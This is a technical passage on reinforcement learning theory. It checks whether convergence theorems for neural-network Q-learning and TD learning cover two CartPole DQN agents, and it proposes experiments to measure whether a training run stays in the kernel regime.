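With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$ exceeds both the limit of 0.67 from Sirignano and Spiliopoulos and the limit of 0.71 from the greedy-action condition. The calculation for on-policy exploration gives a looser limit, with the values staying bounded if $\gamma<\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this requires an $\varepsilon$ below about 0.04. Lightning AI's final value of 0.01 satisfies this, while 0.05 is slightly too high. However, the calculation describes a linear or infinitely wide model without replay, a target network or Adam, so it doesn't cover the agent at either setting.

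There are mismatches on the last two questions as well, and none of the four theorems applies to this agent. Its data policy changes with $\varepsilon$ and with the network, and it acts on its latest weights, while the finite-width bounds describe an average over training.

### A failed check does not predict divergence

These conditions are sufficient for convergence, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. CleanRL's agent has the same discount and violates the same exploration limits, yet it averages 488.69 steps on a version of CartPole where the maximum is 500.

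A high score doesn't prove the values have converged, either. If the true values of two actions are 90 and 89, an agent that estimates them as 300 and 299 still picks the right one. CleanRL logs the average Q-value of each training batch, which gives a quick check on this task. Since no true value exceeds 100, a higher average means the agent is overestimating. An average below 100 doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

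### Changing the agent until a theorem applies

The TD theorem of Cai and colleagues is a reasonable target because it has no exploration condition. Meeting its assumptions takes several changes:

- Freeze the policy, for example by taking a trained agent's ε-greedy policy, and replace the maximum in the target with the value of the action this policy takes next.
- Use only data from that policy. A large replay buffer can stay.
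- Remove the target network, and replace Adam with plain gradient steps no larger than $(1-\gamma)/8=0.00125$.
- Scale the output by $1/\sqrt m$, fix the output weights at $+1$ or $-1$, project the input weights back into the ball after each update, and average them over training.
- Remove the time limit, restart after each failure, and scale every input vector to length 1.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are spread out in every direction, which rules out some input encodings. If the network has a separate input for each action, equal to 1 when the agent takes that action and 0 otherwise, the input for "left" is exactly zero whenever the agent pushes right. This violates the assumption. A single input of $+1$ or $-1$ for the action avoids the problem, as long as the network has no constant input for biases.

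With rewards divided by 100, a typical error of 0.1 requires about 3 billion hidden units and $10^{15}$ updates, ignoring unknown constants. With five inputs, a network of that width has about 16 billion trainable weights. Lightning AI's network has 898 weights in total, and CleanRL's agent makes about 49,000 updates.

The altered agent only estimates how well an existing policy performs, using features that stay close to random, and no longer learns to balance. Its estimate is also too inaccurate to improve the policy. An error of 0.1 corresponds to 10 in the original units, while the two actions have nearly equal values in most upright positions, because a good policy can recover from a push in either direction.

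The theorem of Tian and colleagues allows a network closer to the original size, but it requires smooth units instead of ReLUs and observations rounded to a finite set of states. Its width term is 0.09 at 128 units, which doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy because the bound's hidden constants depend on the ball radius. Tian and colleagues also say they have proved that one-hidden-layer networks converge without the projection if training starts within a distance of order $\sqrt m$ of weights that represent the true values exactly.

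Keeping Q-learning instead means discounting future rewards heavily. The theorem of Sirignano and Spiliopoulos requires $\gamma$ below 0.67, so a reward ten steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. It also requires finitely many states, smooth bounded units, uniformly random actions and unlimited width. Random actions give poor data on this task. The first five scores that Lightning AI's notebook prints, when most actions were random, are between 13 and 21 steps. The cart hardly ever gets near the end of the track in so few steps, so the agent learns almost nothing about that way of failing.

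### Measuring which regime a run is in

The theorems don't settle how this agent behaves, so the next step is to measure it. The network has only 898 weights, so every quantity below can be computed exactly and quickly. The measurements use the saved initial weights $\theta_0$ and a fixed set of test inputs from both early and late in training, with each run repeated over several random seeds.

#### Weight movement

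The simplest measurement is $\lVert\theta_t-\theta_0\rVert/\lVert\theta_0\rVert$, computed separately for each layer. A value around 0.01 is consistent with the kernel regime. A value near 1 is strong evidence against it, but not proof, because multiplying the weights into a ReLU layer by a positive constant and dividing the weights out of it by the same constant changes the weights without changing the output.

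If the algorithm uses a projection, dividing the distance by the ball's radius is also useful, as Tian and colleagues did on CartPole and two other tasks. A ratio that stays at 1 means the projection is limiting how far the weights move, so the result depends on the chosen radius.

#### Kernel change

For a more direct test, compute the tangent kernel between all pairs of test inputs, which gives a matrix $K_t$. Two numbers describe how it has changed since the start:

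$$\frac{\lVert K_t-K_0\rVert}{\lVert K_0\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\langle K_t,K_0\rangle}{\lVert K_t\rVert\,\lVert K_0\rVert},$$

where we treat each matrix as one long vector. If both numbers are close to 1, the kernel has roughly doubled in size but kept its shape, so the network learns faster but generalises in the same way. If the second number drops well below 1, the features have changed, and a theorem with a fixed kernel no longer describes the run.

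Tian and colleagues tracked the change in the gradient at the current state and concluded that their networks were clearly nonlinear. They reported the absolute change, but dividing it by the length of the initial gradient would make networks easier to compare.

#### A linearised copy

The linearised copy is the first-order expansion

$$\hat Q(x;\theta)=Q(x;\theta_0)+\nabla_\theta Q(x;\theta_0)^\top(\theta-\theta_0).$$

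The first step is to evaluate the linear model $\hat Q$ at the real network's current weights. The gap between $\hat Q$ and $Q$ is the linearisation error that the finite-width proofs bound, and it is natural to compare it with how far the values have moved since the start. If the values have moved by 50, a gap of 0.5 means the linear model explains the run well, while a gap of 40 means it explains very little.

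The next step is to train the copy separately, with the same batches and optimiser but its own targets, so that small differences can now build up through bootstrapping. If the copy diverges while the real network stays stable, the changing features are helping to keep the network stable. If the network diverges and the copy doesn't, the nonlinearity is part of the cause. If both diverge in the same way, the kernel and the data are enough to explain the divergence.

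#### A width sweep under each scaling

One check is to train networks with 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 hidden units under both output scales, $1/\sqrt m$ and $1/m$, using plain gradient steps and the step size that matches each scale. Under $1/\sqrt m$, relative weight movement and kernel change should halve each time the width $m$ quadruples. If they don't, either the networks are still too narrow for the theory or something in the agent breaks the theory's assumptions. Under $1/m$, both quantities should level off above zero as the width grows.

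The learned values should also converge as the width grows. If they converge to a poor solution under the kernel scaling, more width won't help. If networks with the $1/m$ scaling learn better at the same width, feature learning is probably useful for the task. Widening the original agent while keeping Adam's step size at 0.01 doesn't test either the kernel limit or the $1/m$ limit.

The closed-form solution of St-Arnaud and colleagues can provide the infinite-width endpoint of the kernel sweep. It requires deterministic transitions, which CartPole has, but it also requires inputs of length 1. The computation grows with the square of the number of batches, so 1,950 updates involve about 2 million pairs of batches and 49,000 updates involve 1.2 billion.

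#### Frozen and on-policy data

Comparing the ordinary agent with two networks that never act can show whether the changing policy matters. The first network trains on a fixed dataset. The second starts from different random weights and trains on the ordinary agent's buffer as it fills, so its data change but don't depend on its own errors.

If the values grow without bound on the fixed dataset, the divergence doesn't require a changing policy. If they settle on that dataset but keep changing in both other networks, the shifting data are the likely cause. If only the ordinary agent stays stable, its own actions are probably correcting its overestimates, as in the calculation for on-policy exploration.

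This comparison is fair only if the fixed dataset is large and varied. Once the agent balances the pole for 200 steps at a time, a buffer of 1,000 transitions holds only about five episodes and perhaps no falls. A network trained on a buffer without falls could badly overestimate the value of a tilting pole.
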